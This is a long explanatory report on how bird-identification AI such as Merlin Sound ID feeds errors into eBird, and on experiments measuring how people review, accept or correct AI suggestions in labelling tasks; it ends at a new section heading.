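Merlin's Sound ID feature turns sound into a spectrogram, like the pictures of detector noise in Gravity Spy, and a model lists the species while the phone is still recording. Sound ID launched in June 2021 and covered birds of the United States and Canada, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Merlin Sound ID*. TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app will turn millions* reported in July 2026 that the app could identify more than 2,000 species and had been downloaded over 40 million times.

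Users who want to keep their sightings enter them in eBird as a checklist, which lists the birds from one outing. Streby and three anonymous colleagues, in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* (2026), describe what happens next:

1. Software compares each species with what eBird expects in that area in that week. Volunteer reviewers who know the region can adjust these filters, which also set the largest number of each species that eBird expects.
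2. If the bird is expected, the record enters the database immediately. About 94% of records do.
3. If the bird is unexpected, the user has to add a note. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the record, sometimes after emailing the user for more evidence.
4. Accepted records appear on public maps and in the data that scientists download. Rejected ones don't.

Reviewers can also reject an expected record later, but they rarely do. iNaturalist's highest grade requires a second person's agreement, but eBird accepts an expected bird on one person's report. If that person copied the name from Merlin, it's possible that no person identified the bird.

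### Merlin and people in a Maine forest

Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports a 2023 study in a forest preserve in Maine. Goodman and staff of the Schoodic Institute carried out 144 paired point counts and compared each person's results with Merlin's. In a point count, an observer stays in one place for a set time, often ten minutes, and records every bird seen or heard.

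| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 382 | 222 |
| Precision | 92% | 86% |
| Species that only they identified correctly | 8 | 4 |

LPO Tarn's *Intelligence artificielle à l'écoute des oiseaux* (2025) lists the four species that people missed: the chipping sparrow, eastern phoebe, palm warbler and song sparrow. People found three of the eight species that Merlin missed by sight: the barred owl, Cooper's hawk and pine siskin. Goodman recalls in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in point-count surveys* that the owl never made a sound. Merlin therefore fell short partly because it identifies birds only by sound.

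People found many more birds than Merlin, although the two had fairly similar precision. The precision figures imply that each made roughly 30 to 36 wrong identifications.

Over the whole study, Merlin also reported 12 species that weren't there. Unless people wrongly reported some of the same species, only four of the 16 species that Merlin alone named were present. Someone using Merlin to add to their own list at this site therefore had reason to doubt any species they hadn't noticed themselves.

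When the team ran Merlin on two devices at once, the lists differed on 57% of counts. Goodman suggests that the devices' microphones or positions may be responsible. One extra species is enough to make two lists differ, so 57% is not the rate of disagreement about any particular bird. Still, what a user reports can depend on the phone.

Goodman recommends using Merlin as a second observer in surveys, with a person settling disagreements and checking for false detections. The study compared people against Merlin but didn't test this arrangement, so it can't show how many of Merlin's mistakes a person would catch after reading its list. A beginner would presumably catch fewer than a trained surveyor. The results also come from one forest, and Merlin's accuracy varies with the species and background noise.

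### Mistakes that the filters accept

Goodman gives the example of Merlin mistaking a red squirrel for a hairy woodpecker. If hairy woodpeckers live in the area all year, the filter accepts the record. If Merlin instead reports a South American jay in a Michigan garden, the filter flags the record for a reviewer. Both kinds of mistake happen, but the second is much easier to notice.

Suppose users enter 1,000 of Merlin's identifications without checking them, and 14% are wrong, as in Maine. If a tenth of the 140 wrong identifications are unusual for the place and date, the filters flag 14. Even if reviewers reject all 14 and accept every correct identification, 126 of the 986 accepted records, or 12.8%, are wrong. If the filters flagged half of the wrong identifications, 7.5% of accepted records would still be wrong. Better reviewers couldn't reduce either percentage, because reviewers normally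 see only what the filters flag.

Merlin's use of location may make this problem harder to spot. The app now reminds users to turn on location services so it can narrow its suggestions to birds found in the area, according to Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*. This should prevent many absurd identifications, but most of the remaining mistakes will be reports of local species, which eBird's filters are designed to accept.

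A local species can still be implausible in a particular habitat. John Williamson, a guide for Norfolk Wildlife Trust in England, found that Merlin repeatedly identified high-pitched calls as a spotted flycatcher in the middle of a large reedbed, where the bird is very unlikely to be, according to *Merlin the App* on Suzanne's Mom's Blog. A filter that covers a whole area for a week doesn't account for differences between habitats within it, such as a reedbed and the wood beside it.

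Merlin makes other mistakes because it analyses sound three seconds at a time. Telling a Philadelphia vireo from the more common red-eyed vireo requires hearing the rhythm of a longer stretch of song. For a similar reason, Merlin often names the species that a mockingbird is copying, whereas a person listening for a minute can hear that one bird is doing a series of imitations. If the copied species is common locally, nothing flags the record.

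Researchers can allow for some random mistakes, but mistakes that mostly go in one direction are more damaging. In *eBird data will never be reliable for some species*, Tony describes checking newly uploaded photographs nearly every day for misidentified birds. Tony found that between 7% and 15% of photographs labelled as sharp-shinned or Cooper's hawks were wrong, and most of these showed Cooper's hawks that users had called sharp-shinned. These are mainly people's mistakes, and Tony's records aren't a random sample, but they show that plausible errors persist even when there is a photograph to check.

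Suppose an area has 100 sightings of sharp-shinned hawks and 300 of Cooper's hawks, and users report 10% of the Cooper's hawks as sharp-shinned. eBird then shows 130 sharp-shinned hawks, 30 of them false. If sightings of Cooper's hawks double the next year, eBird shows 160 sharp-shinned hawks, an apparent increase of 23%, although their number hasn't changed. If Merlin consistently confuses one common bird with another, it could have the same effect, and the size of the error might change whenever Cornell updates the model.

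### Nineteen thousand invented birds

In 2017, four years before Sound ID appeared, Streby and colleagues tested eBird's filters and reviewers by submitting false records. The audit therefore tests eBird's review system and not Merlin, but a wrong identification from Merlin goes through the same system.

The team created 196 simulated users, four in each state except Hawaii, and gave each one a list of birds supposedly seen before joining. The users then submitted 1,188 checklists containing 19,491 birds that nobody had seen. To make the lists believable, the team copied about 75% of the species from real lists that other users had recently submitted nearby.

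In the spring, each user also reported one bird slightly outside its expected place or season. One reported a fox sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on 9 May. The filter's expected season for the species had ended after the first week of the month. The notes supporting these records were only two words long, such as "Saw Well". The ethics board at the team's university ordered it to exclude some records from the results.

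| Invented records | Submitted | Included in the results | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected species | 19,296 | 19,295 | 19,295 | 0 |
| Unexpected species | 195 | 93 | 27 (29%) | 66 (71%) |

Streby and colleagues call the result near-total "confirmation bias", meaning that eBird accepts reports that fit expectations and rejects most that don't, whether or not the reports are true. The term describes the outcome of the whole system, since the audit didn't examine how individual reviewers decided.

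The first half of this claim is well supported, though the filters are built to accept expected birds, so 19,295 acceptances are little more evidence than a few dozen would have been. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. The team concludes that eBird accepts at most 29% of true but unexpected sightings, but every sighting in the audit was false, so reviewers were right to reject the ones they did. A birder who really saw a late fox sparrow might have a photograph, a recording or a better description to persuade the reviewers.

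The 29% is harder to interpret because 102 records were excluded. The ethics board prohibited the use of data gathered after the team had replied to a reviewer's email, so the excluded records seem to be the ones on which a reviewer had asked for evidence. Asking for evidence is the part of the process most likely to separate good records from bad. With the excluded records counted, the acceptance rate would be anywhere from 14%, if reviewers eventually accepted none of them, to 66%, if they accepted all.

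It's also unclear how many of the other 66 records reviewers rejected. The team couldn't distinguish a rejected record from one that no reviewer had opened, and counted both as rejected. It reports that 34% of the unexpected records received no apparent scrutiny in the following months. If that means 34% of the original 195, it comes to 66 records, the same number counted as rejected. In that case, the problem might have been that reviewers were short of time.

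In a comment on the page for *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore argued that the system had worked as intended because it kept out most of the false records that triggered its controls. Lin-Moore thought the team could have learned how the filters worked by asking eBird, and called the paper's conclusions "overreaching in the extreme". Lin-Moore also objected to deceiving volunteer reviewers about the sightings and the people reporting them.

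Streby and colleagues reply in the paper that audits of websites require deception and that their audit could not have affected other research. The invented records were a tiny share of the database, gave no counts of birds and resembled real records from the same places. The team deleted them in January 2020. But anyone who had downloaded the data before then could still have them, and reviewers had spent unpaid time checking invented records.

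eBird doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the audit. In its first version, Streby and colleagues wrote that members of Cornell had accused Streby of unlawful behaviour and research misconduct in 2019, which the paper rejects.

The filters could also make a gradual change in where birds live look sudden in the data. When a species spreads to a new area, the filters flag the first true reports, but once reviewers update the filter, later reports pass automatically. Streby and colleagues didn't test for this effect. Lin-Moore pointed out that they could have by comparing eBird with other surveys of birds whose ranges are known to have expanded.

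They also object that some Cornell analyses judge users' skill by the proportion of expected species each user reports. This objection matters more now that people use Merlin, because a beginner who copied every local bird from Merlin's list could look more skilled than someone who reported only the birds they recognised.

### More reports for reviewers

Tim Carney, who reviews eBird records for several counties in Maryland, told Audubon that he used to have to email users about as many as 50 reports in a typical migration season. The workload has since grown dramatically, which Carney attributes to people relying on Merlin. Reports of Philadelphia vireos have risen especially sharply. Jason Thiele, a reviewer in Wisconsin, said even experienced birders have trouble telling them from red-eyed vireos.

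An increase in reports may come from birds that people used to miss, rather than from errors. Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, told Audubon that birders had probably been overlooking Philadelphia vireos and that Merlin was helping to correct this. The team has also seen more reports of birds with very high-pitched songs, such as blackpoll warblers and golden-crowned kinglets, which people with high-frequency hearing loss easily miss.

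Both explanations could be true for the same species. If an area used to have 20 correct reports of Philadelphia vireos a year and now has 60 reports, eBird's totals can't show whether the additional 40 are Philadelphia vireos, misidentified red-eyed vireos or a mixture.

No study appears to have measured how many false records in eBird come from Merlin. Jenna Curtis, eBird's project leader, told Audubon that the team was looking into whether Merlin was adding bias to the database or removing it. Researchers could investigate by having experts identify the birds in a random sample of Merlin's recordings without seeing Merlin's answers. They would also need to know which of those birds users had entered in eBird. Using only recordings that users chose to upload would probably give too favourable a result, because careful users are more likely to upload.

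### What users are supposed to do

Cornell's guidance puts the responsibility for checking on the user. eBird tells people to verify every suggestion independently and not to report a bird if they haven't done so. They should:

- compare their recording with Merlin's examples
- consider whether the habitat, season and behaviour fit
- try to see the bird
- upload the recording, with the time of the call if the bird is rare.

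Checking Merlin's suggestions is hard for the people most likely to need the app. Someone who can't tell two vireos apart by ear may not be able to do so by comparing their spectrograms either. Automation bias may also lead users to trust Merlin's suggestion over what they hear. An eBird checklist doesn't show whether a user followed the advice, because a species identified by ear can look the same as one copied from Merlin.

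Reviewers can check an identification against a recording, but users may now be less likely to have one. In *A Word About the Merlin App*, Prappas (2026) noticed that after an update, Merlin no longer saved recordings unless users pressed a button.

Uploaded recordings also help train Merlin. eBird warns that the accuracy of users' photographs and recordings directly affects the accuracy of its identification tools. A squirrel recording labeled as a hairy woodpecker could become a training example, much like the misidentified cicada shells on iNaturalist.

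### A second opinion on photographs

For photographs, Cornell has reversed the order, so the user names the bird before seeing the machine's answer. According to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*, a model checks every photograph uploaded to a checklist and may suggest a different species. The page gives no launch date for the check, but Tony dates it to April 2025.

The model suggests a different species only if it rates the reported species as very unlikely to be in the photograph and the other species as very likely. The suggested species must also be known to occur in the region on that date. These conditions should prevent most false alarms, but they let many errors pass. For example, if a user photographs a rare bird and gives it a common bird's name, the model makes no suggestion, even when it has identified the bird correctly.

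The check can also lead users to change a correct name. If a snipe is half hidden in grass next to a more visible bird, the model may identify only the other bird. eBird advises users who still believe they are right to keep their identification and explain why in a note. It hasn't published figures on how often the suggestions are correct or how often users accept them. The check doesn't cover records without a photograph, which are the majority.

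### Sending identifications straight to eBird

Cornell plans to have eBird collect Merlin's detections automatically, according to a Guardian report carried in Enviweb's *Birdsong data from Merlin ID app to help global biodiversity project* (July 2026). Jessie Barry, one of Merlin's leaders, said the aim was to use the detections to monitor bird populations.

Suzanne's Mom's Blog, which quotes the Guardian's report at length, says the European Bird Census Council recommends against using Merlin in official surveys of breeding birds. Richard Gregory of the RSPB, a British bird charity, welcomed the app's popularity but said it had identified a pet dachshund as a mallard. He added that non-experts might not notice such a mistake. Barry replied that research teams experienced with this kind of data would handle quality problems, and that having more data was better than not collecting it.

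Mallards are expected almost anywhere in Britain, so eBird's filters would probably accept a record of one even if Merlin had mistaken a dachshund for it. At present, the dog's owner can leave the mallard off the checklist. Automatic collection could remove that step, which is often the only check on a plausible mistake.

How researchers can use the detections depends on how Cornell stores them, which isn't yet clear. If Cornell keeps them separate from users' own sightings, and keeps the recordings and confidence scores, researchers could treat them as uncertain evidence, as Haucke's team did with SpeciesNet's labels. Researchers would also avoid the bias in current checklists that comes from users choosing which of Merlin's suggestions to report. But they would have to allow for differences between phones, because a change in the microphones people carry could look like a change in bird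 numbers.

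## Experiments on why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Merlin's users may enter a wrong bird in eBird because they trust the app too much, can't tell two songs apart or don't want to spend time checking. Experiments can help separate these causes because researchers know which suggestions are wrong and can change one part of the task at a time.

### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a suggested figure for one year and one "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions linked to its business. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves,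 imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers randomly varied three things:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the right one or didn't.
- Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, by being among the most accurate 10%.

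Only the other seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them had wrong suggestions. The team measured accuracy (the share of suggestions that people judged correctly), undercorrection, overcorrection, and how often people marked a suggestion as incorrect. A wrong figure counted as caught once someone had flagged it, even if that person then typed in another wrong figure, so the corrected data could be worse than the accuracy scores imply.

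Accuracy was 68% when people had to supply a correction and 66% when they didn't. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already doing their best. The quality of the first three suggestions didn't matter either. The paper doesn't mention any feedback during the task, so people could tell that the AI had started badly only if they noticed its mistakes themselves.

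The kind of mistake mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke the rules on which figures to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion, from a BlackBerry table, was also hard to judge without knowing the two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, and only 21% of people accepted it.

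Lack of knowledge therefore led people both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. If the four wrong suggestions included one of each type, people caught about two-thirds of them. Since their overall accuracy was about 67%, they must also have rejected about a third of the right ones, mostly because of the BlackBerry table. They still improved on the suggestions, since only three of the seven were right. But by the break-even formula, their review would have made the data worse if the AI had been wrong less than about a third of the time. Without the BlackBerry table, that threshold would be about 13%.

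### Why people flagged less when they had to supply a correction

Marking a suggestion as correct finished the screen. In one version of the task, reviewers who marked it as incorrect also had to find the right figure and type it in, so an unsure reviewer could save effort by accepting the suggestion. Survey researchers have seen similar behaviour when one answer leads to extra questions and another doesn't. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), reviewers also miss errors because reviewing can be almost as tedious as labelling, and people avoid the effort when they can.

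The requirement also made people less likely to reject right suggestions. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the study, reports the effects as log-odds, which convert to a percentage like this:

rate = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

One reference group was Asian American women aged 18 to 34 who liked AI less than average, were among the fastest quarter of participants, had no bonus, and whose first three suggestions were right. For this group, *x* was −0.775 for accepting a wrong suggestion, which gives a rate of 32%. Having to supply a correction added 0.106, which raises the rate to 34%. The table shows this and some of the thesis's other estimates, converted in the same way.

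| | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 32% | 37% |
| Had to supply a correction | 34% | 32% |
| Liked AI more than average | 39% | 35% |
| Spent more time (third quarter) | 19% | 41% |

The rise from 32% to 34% in this model could be due to chance. Beck and colleagues do report more undercorrection when they compare the two versions of the task directly, but the evidence for the fall in overcorrection is stronger. That fall could have come from people avoiding effort, or from people looking for the right figure and finding that the AI had already given it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

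Which effect matters more depends on how accurate the machine is. With the rates in the table, and a machine that labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly, requiring a correction would let through about two more wrong labels but save nearly 50 right ones. These people would still spoil so many right labels that their review wouldn't be worthwhile. But the example shows that making disagreement harder can sometimes improve the final labels, even though people miss more errors.

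### Attitudes to AI, and time spent

About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were more sceptical of AI rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. In the thesis's estimates, people who liked AI more than average accepted 39% of wrong suggestions, compared with 32% for the others.

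Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the thesis, time spent on the task and some ethnic differences had larger effects. People in the third quartile for time spent accepted 19% of wrong suggestions, compared with 32% in the fastest quartile, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

The researchers didn't control reviewers' attitudes or how long they took, so making people more sceptical or slower wouldn't necessarily make them better reviewers. Scepticism probably helped partly because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the extra rejections could easily do more harm than good.

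### What carries over to volunteers

The participants were experienced online workers in the United States who had typically completed more than 500 earlier tasks. They were paid a fixed amount, so they had a reason to finish quickly. Volunteers do not have that reason, and many choose a project because they already know something about its subject, such as birds or galaxies. Beck and colleagues warn that volunteers' motivation and biases may differ from those of paid workers.

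Limited knowledge should affect volunteers in much the same way. Someone who doesn't know the rule for Scope 2 is like someone who can't tell an aardwolf from a striped hyena, and paying either of them more wouldn't help. The extra effort of disagreeing probably affects volunteers too, since iNaturalist users can also accept a suggestion with one tap but may need to search for a better name. A volunteer who finds corrections tedious can also leave the project, which a paid worker is less likely to do.

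The finding on attitudes is harder to apply. If a project lets people choose whether to work with AI, those who agree may like it more than average and, if the association holds, accept more of its mistakes. But the experiment included no volunteers, and ten tables are too few to show how people review after a thousand.

The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people would have made by themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people that did include control groups. The tasks had several reasonable answers, and reviewing a language model's suggestions could change the mix of labels that people gave. Suggestions can therefore affect people's judgement even when the resulting labels can't be called errors.

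### Colours that mark uncertain boxes

Confidence scores might help reviewers by showing them where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 paid participants, who adjusted boxes that a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street photographs. Each person reviewed 15 images. Half the participants saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue, for low uncertainty about the box's position, to red, for high uncertainty.

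The team scored each box by its overlap with a box that the researchers had drawn:

overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

If the model's box is the right size, 100 pixels wide, but 10 pixels too far to the left, it shares a strip 90 pixels wide with the correct box. Together the two boxes cover a width of 110 pixels, so the overlap is 90/110, or 82%.

| | Average overlap | Time per image |
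|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 86.9% | – |
| People without colours | 88.3% | 26.7 seconds |
| People with colours | 89.0% | 24.8 seconds |

The colours improved quality by 0.7 percentage points, which is small, but review without them had added only 1.4 points. People who saw the colours also worked 7.2% faster. The colours had no clear benefit on easy images, but people who saw them improved the boxes more on medium images and finished about 2.8 seconds sooner on difficult ones.

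The evidence for these gains isn't especially strong. The difference in speed was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looked for an improvement but not a slowdown. After the team adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, the gain in quality was no longer significant across all images, though it was still significant for the medium and difficult ones. The quality score also covered only objects the model had already found, so the study doesn't show whether coloured boxes make people more or less likely to notice a pedestrian with no box.

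Without the colours, people edited uncertain boxes less often than certain ones, even though the uncertain boxes needed more correction. One possible reason is that the certain boxes usually surround clearly visible cars, so a slightly loose edge is easy to see, while nobody can be sure where a half-hidden car ends. With colours, the pattern reversed, and people edited red boxes more and blue boxes less, although the instructions told them to check every box.

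### When a blue border hides an error

Editing fewer blue boxes saves time if those boxes are accurate. The team had calibrated the model's uncertainty scores beforehand, so the colours were a reasonable guide in this experiment, but they might not be in another project.

Suppose a model draws 1,000 boxes, marks 800 blue and 200 red, and gets 100 of the boxes wrong. Without colours, reviewers fix half of the wrong boxes. With colours, they fix 80% of the wrong red ones but only 20% of the wrong blue ones.

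| Where the 100 wrong boxes are | Errors left without colours | Errors left with colours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blue, 80 red | 50 (10 blue) | 32 (16 blue) |
| 50 blue, 50 red | 50 (25 blue) | 50 (40 blue) |
| 80 blue, 20 red | 50 (40 blue) | 68 (64 blue) |

In the top row, 2.5% of blue boxes and 40% of red ones are wrong, and review with colours removes 18 more errors than ordinary review. In the bottom row, 10% of both are wrong, so the colours don't show which boxes are more likely to be wrong, and using them leaves 18 more errors than ordinary review. With these reviewers, the colours help only if fewer than half of the errors are on blue boxes.

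Even in the top row, the number of wrong blue boxes that remain rises from 10 to 16. A well-calibrated signal can therefore reduce total errors while leaving more of the confident ones uncorrected. This is a problem if the confident errors follow a pattern, such as the model always mistaking a rare animal for a common one.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking people to review blue boxes explicitly, and monitoring how often they correct them. A low correction rate could mean either that blue boxes are accurate or that people have stopped looking at them. To find out which, a project could remove the colours from a random sample of blue boxes and ask people to check those carefully.

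### Learning to distrust a confidence score

Reviewers may also learn that a machine is overconfident. To test this, Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence in that answer. The participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours secretly had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

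When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten of 50. They had also become better at recognising its right answers and accepted 92% of them. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into the chance that a person thinks it is right, *v*:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

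Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. After each answer, they adjusted both values according to how surprising the result was.

This learning depended on immediate feedback, which most volunteers don't get when they review new data. It also worked because the overconfident AI still gave its wrong answers lower confidence scores (typically about 50%) than its right ones (about 88%), so people could learn to accept only answers with higher scores. That strategy wouldn't help them catch an error that scores 95% when most right answers do too.

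Other evidence on showing confidence is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence. But when *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested people answering questions with an AI's help, confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. The quality of the AI's explanations made a substantial difference.

### Identifying bumblebees with a model's help

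A confidence score gives volunteers no way to give the model information. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, tested a website where volunteers could change the model's suggestions by describing what they saw. The model had learned to recognise the site's 22 bumblebee species from photographs sent in by the British public.

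A volunteer sees a photograph of a bee, the model's three most likely species and a key to visible features, such as the order of the stripes behind the head. If the volunteer selects a stripe pattern, the website removes any suggestion that doesn't match it and shows the next most likely species that does. The website also gives tips on telling the suggested species apart. The volunteer can submit any species, including one the website has removed, and then learns whether the answer was right.

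The team compared this with an older version that had the key but no model. One set of 49 photographs showed mostly common species, and a harder set of 35 covered 21 of the 22 species.

| Who decided | Easier photographs | Harder photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the key only | 64.4% right | 46.7% right |
| Model alone | 58.5% | 45.4% |
| Volunteers with the model's suggestions | 68.2% | 59.2% |
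| Model, after the volunteer's answer | 77.4% | 50.4% |

For the last row, the researchers divided the species into five groups of look-alikes. They replaced the volunteer's answer with the model's highest-ranked suggestion from the same group, or kept the volunteer's answer if none of the three suggestions belonged to that group. This was the most accurate method on the easier photographs, apparently because volunteers could recognise the right general type of bee and the model was better at choosing among similar species. On the harder photographs, the volunteers' own answers were more accurate.

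Wrong suggestions didn't seem to mislead volunteers. When the right species wasn't among the model's original three suggestions, accuracy on the easier photographs was 41% with suggestions and 35% without them, and accuracy on the harder ones was 59% in both cases. Volunteers with suggestions spent about 31 seconds on these photographs, as long as those without, which suggests that they were still examining the bee. The percentages are only a rough guide, because some don't fit the overall results. For example, volunteers without suggestions scored at least 50% on the harder photographs whether or not the model had the right answer, yet their reported average is 46.7%.

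A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign volunteers to the two versions. The older one ran until 2020 and the new one replaced it, so different volunteers used them in different years. Volunteers could also turn the model off. The analysis accounted for differences between volunteers and between photographs, but it can't rule out that the later volunteers knew more about bees.

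### Combining the volunteer's answer with the model's

The volunteer and the model may still disagree at the end. Sharma and colleagues combined their answers using Bayes' rule, as in the Gravity Spy example, but written in odds, where odds of 3 mean that something is three times as likely to be true as false:

O(*H* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = O(*H*) × Λ₁ × Λ₂, where Λ = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

*H* is the hypothesis that the bee belongs to a certain species, and O(*H*) is the odds of this before anyone looks at the photograph. *E*₁ is the volunteer's answer and *E*₂ is the model's. Each Λ measures how much more often that answer occurs for this species than for all the others. The team estimated these values from past answers about photographs in which experts had confirmed the species.

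Suppose one photograph in ten shows a rare bee, so the starting odds are 1/9. A volunteer labels a photograph as the rare bee. Volunteers do this for 60% of photographs that show it and 5% of those that don't, so Λ₁ is 60/5 = 12 and the odds rise to 1.33, a 57% chance. The model labels the same photograph as a common bee, which it does for 40% of the rare bee's photographs and 10% of the others. Λ₂ is therefore 40/10 = 4, and the odds rise to 5.33, an 84% chance. The model's wrong label makes the right one more likely because the formula accounts for how often the model mistakes the rare bee for this common one.

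Across both sets of photographs, the combined answers were right 66% of the time. The figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 63% if either the volunteer or the model has the final say after seeing the other's input. The method can also identify doubtful answers. When the team kept only answers with odds above 1, meaning that one species was more likely than all the others together, 91.8% of the answers remained and accuracy rose to 70.3%. This implies that fewer than a quarter of the discarded answers were right, so sending those to an expert would be worthwhile.

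The formula assumes independent answers, but the volunteer has already seen the model's suggestions, so the odds may be too high. The 66% was measured and doesn't depend on this assumption, but it comes from only 84 photographs. If the team tested the formula on new answers to photographs it had already used to estimate the odds, the method would probably do worse on new bees.

### Judging before seeing the answer

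One possible remedy for undercorrection is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers and showed no similar sign of over-reliance.

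In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's prediction. Each extra point of confidence reduced their odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. For example, someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they had been one point more confident. This analysis doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. In the data Berger's team analysed, people who judged first usually resisted contradictory advice whether it was right or wrong, so judging first can replace some undercorrection with overcorrection.

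A first answer is also useful for measurement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, counts automation bias only when someone's first estimate was right, the AI was wrong, and the person's final answer was wrong too. This separates people who followed the AI into a mistake from those who would have made one anyway. For numerical estimates, the researchers also calculate how far people move towards the AI:

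shift = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If a person first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the person settles on 30%, the shift is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The shift is 0 if the person keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's figure.

None of these experiments tested volunteers on a citizen science project. Asking for two answers also takes more time, so a fair test would compare judging first with spending the same time on a second blind vote.

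### Making correction easier

The company reports experiment is the most direct test of this remedy. Removing the need to type a correction also made people reject more correct suggestions, so the remedy seems most useful when the machine is often wrong and reviewers can recognise its mistakes.

Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with one group marking errors and another correcting them. Flagging an error would then create no extra work for the first group, and the second group could reject false alarms. The researchers didn't test this. The second group could introduce new errors if it assumed that every flagged label was wrong.

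The bumblebee website offers another approach, since selecting a stripe pattern is easier than searching for the right species among 22. But the new version added the model, its tips and the changing suggestions at once. Comparing two versions with the same model, only one of which let volunteers filter its suggestions, would show whether easier correction caused any of the gain.

### Planting known errors

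A project can mix deliberate mistakes into the labels that volunteers check. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They were better at noticing when the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it had missed something (40%).

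Applying the break-even formula to these two rates shows that, if people acted on every objection, this review would improve the ratings only when the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But the experts often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings, so a project has to decide whether an objection alone is enough to change a label.

The estimate depends on which errors are planted. In the company reports experiment, people caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of mistakes about the rules, so a project that planted only obvious mistakes would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. A better test would use real machine errors that experts have already found, such as aardwolves labelled as hyenas. The estimate is also imprecise if too few errors are planted. If volunteers catch 22 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 58%.

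Planted errors might also make people more alert, but the experiment with experts doesn't show this, because it had no comparison group that reviewed ratings without planted errors. Telling volunteers immediately whether they were right, as Gravity Spy does, could provide the feedback that people in Li and Steyvers's experiment needed in order to learn. The project would have to remove the planted errors afterwards, and should tell volunteers that it uses them.

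### Warning reviewers

A simple remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented medical task. In the first experiment, 175 students classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave the right answer for most of the 60 pictures but the wrong answer for all 10 that had 40% dark cells. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

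The group told about the AI's 20% error rate made fewer mistakes on the misleading pictures than the group told nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted task. By then, people without a warning had begun to follow the AI more. The paper concludes that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the groups given those two messages did not differ significantly when compared directly. The main measure also covered only pictures the AI got wrong, so it can't show whether warned people rejected more of its right answers.

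A general warning about possible errors and biases also helped in a second experiment, with 198 people. In the third experiment, people who had received a warning still made more errors than a group that worked without the AI, so the warning reduced the AI's harmful influence but didn't remove it.

Knowing how often a machine is wrong may not be enough to catch its mistakes. In the first experiment, the students who had received no accuracy information estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true figure of about 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, yet these students had followed more of its wrong advice. A volunteer who knows that one label in six is wrong still doesn't know which ones to check. Telling volunteers about the model's usual mistakes, for example that it often labels badgers as foxes, might work better, but these experiments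 didn't test such warnings.

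## General-purpose AI models as labellers

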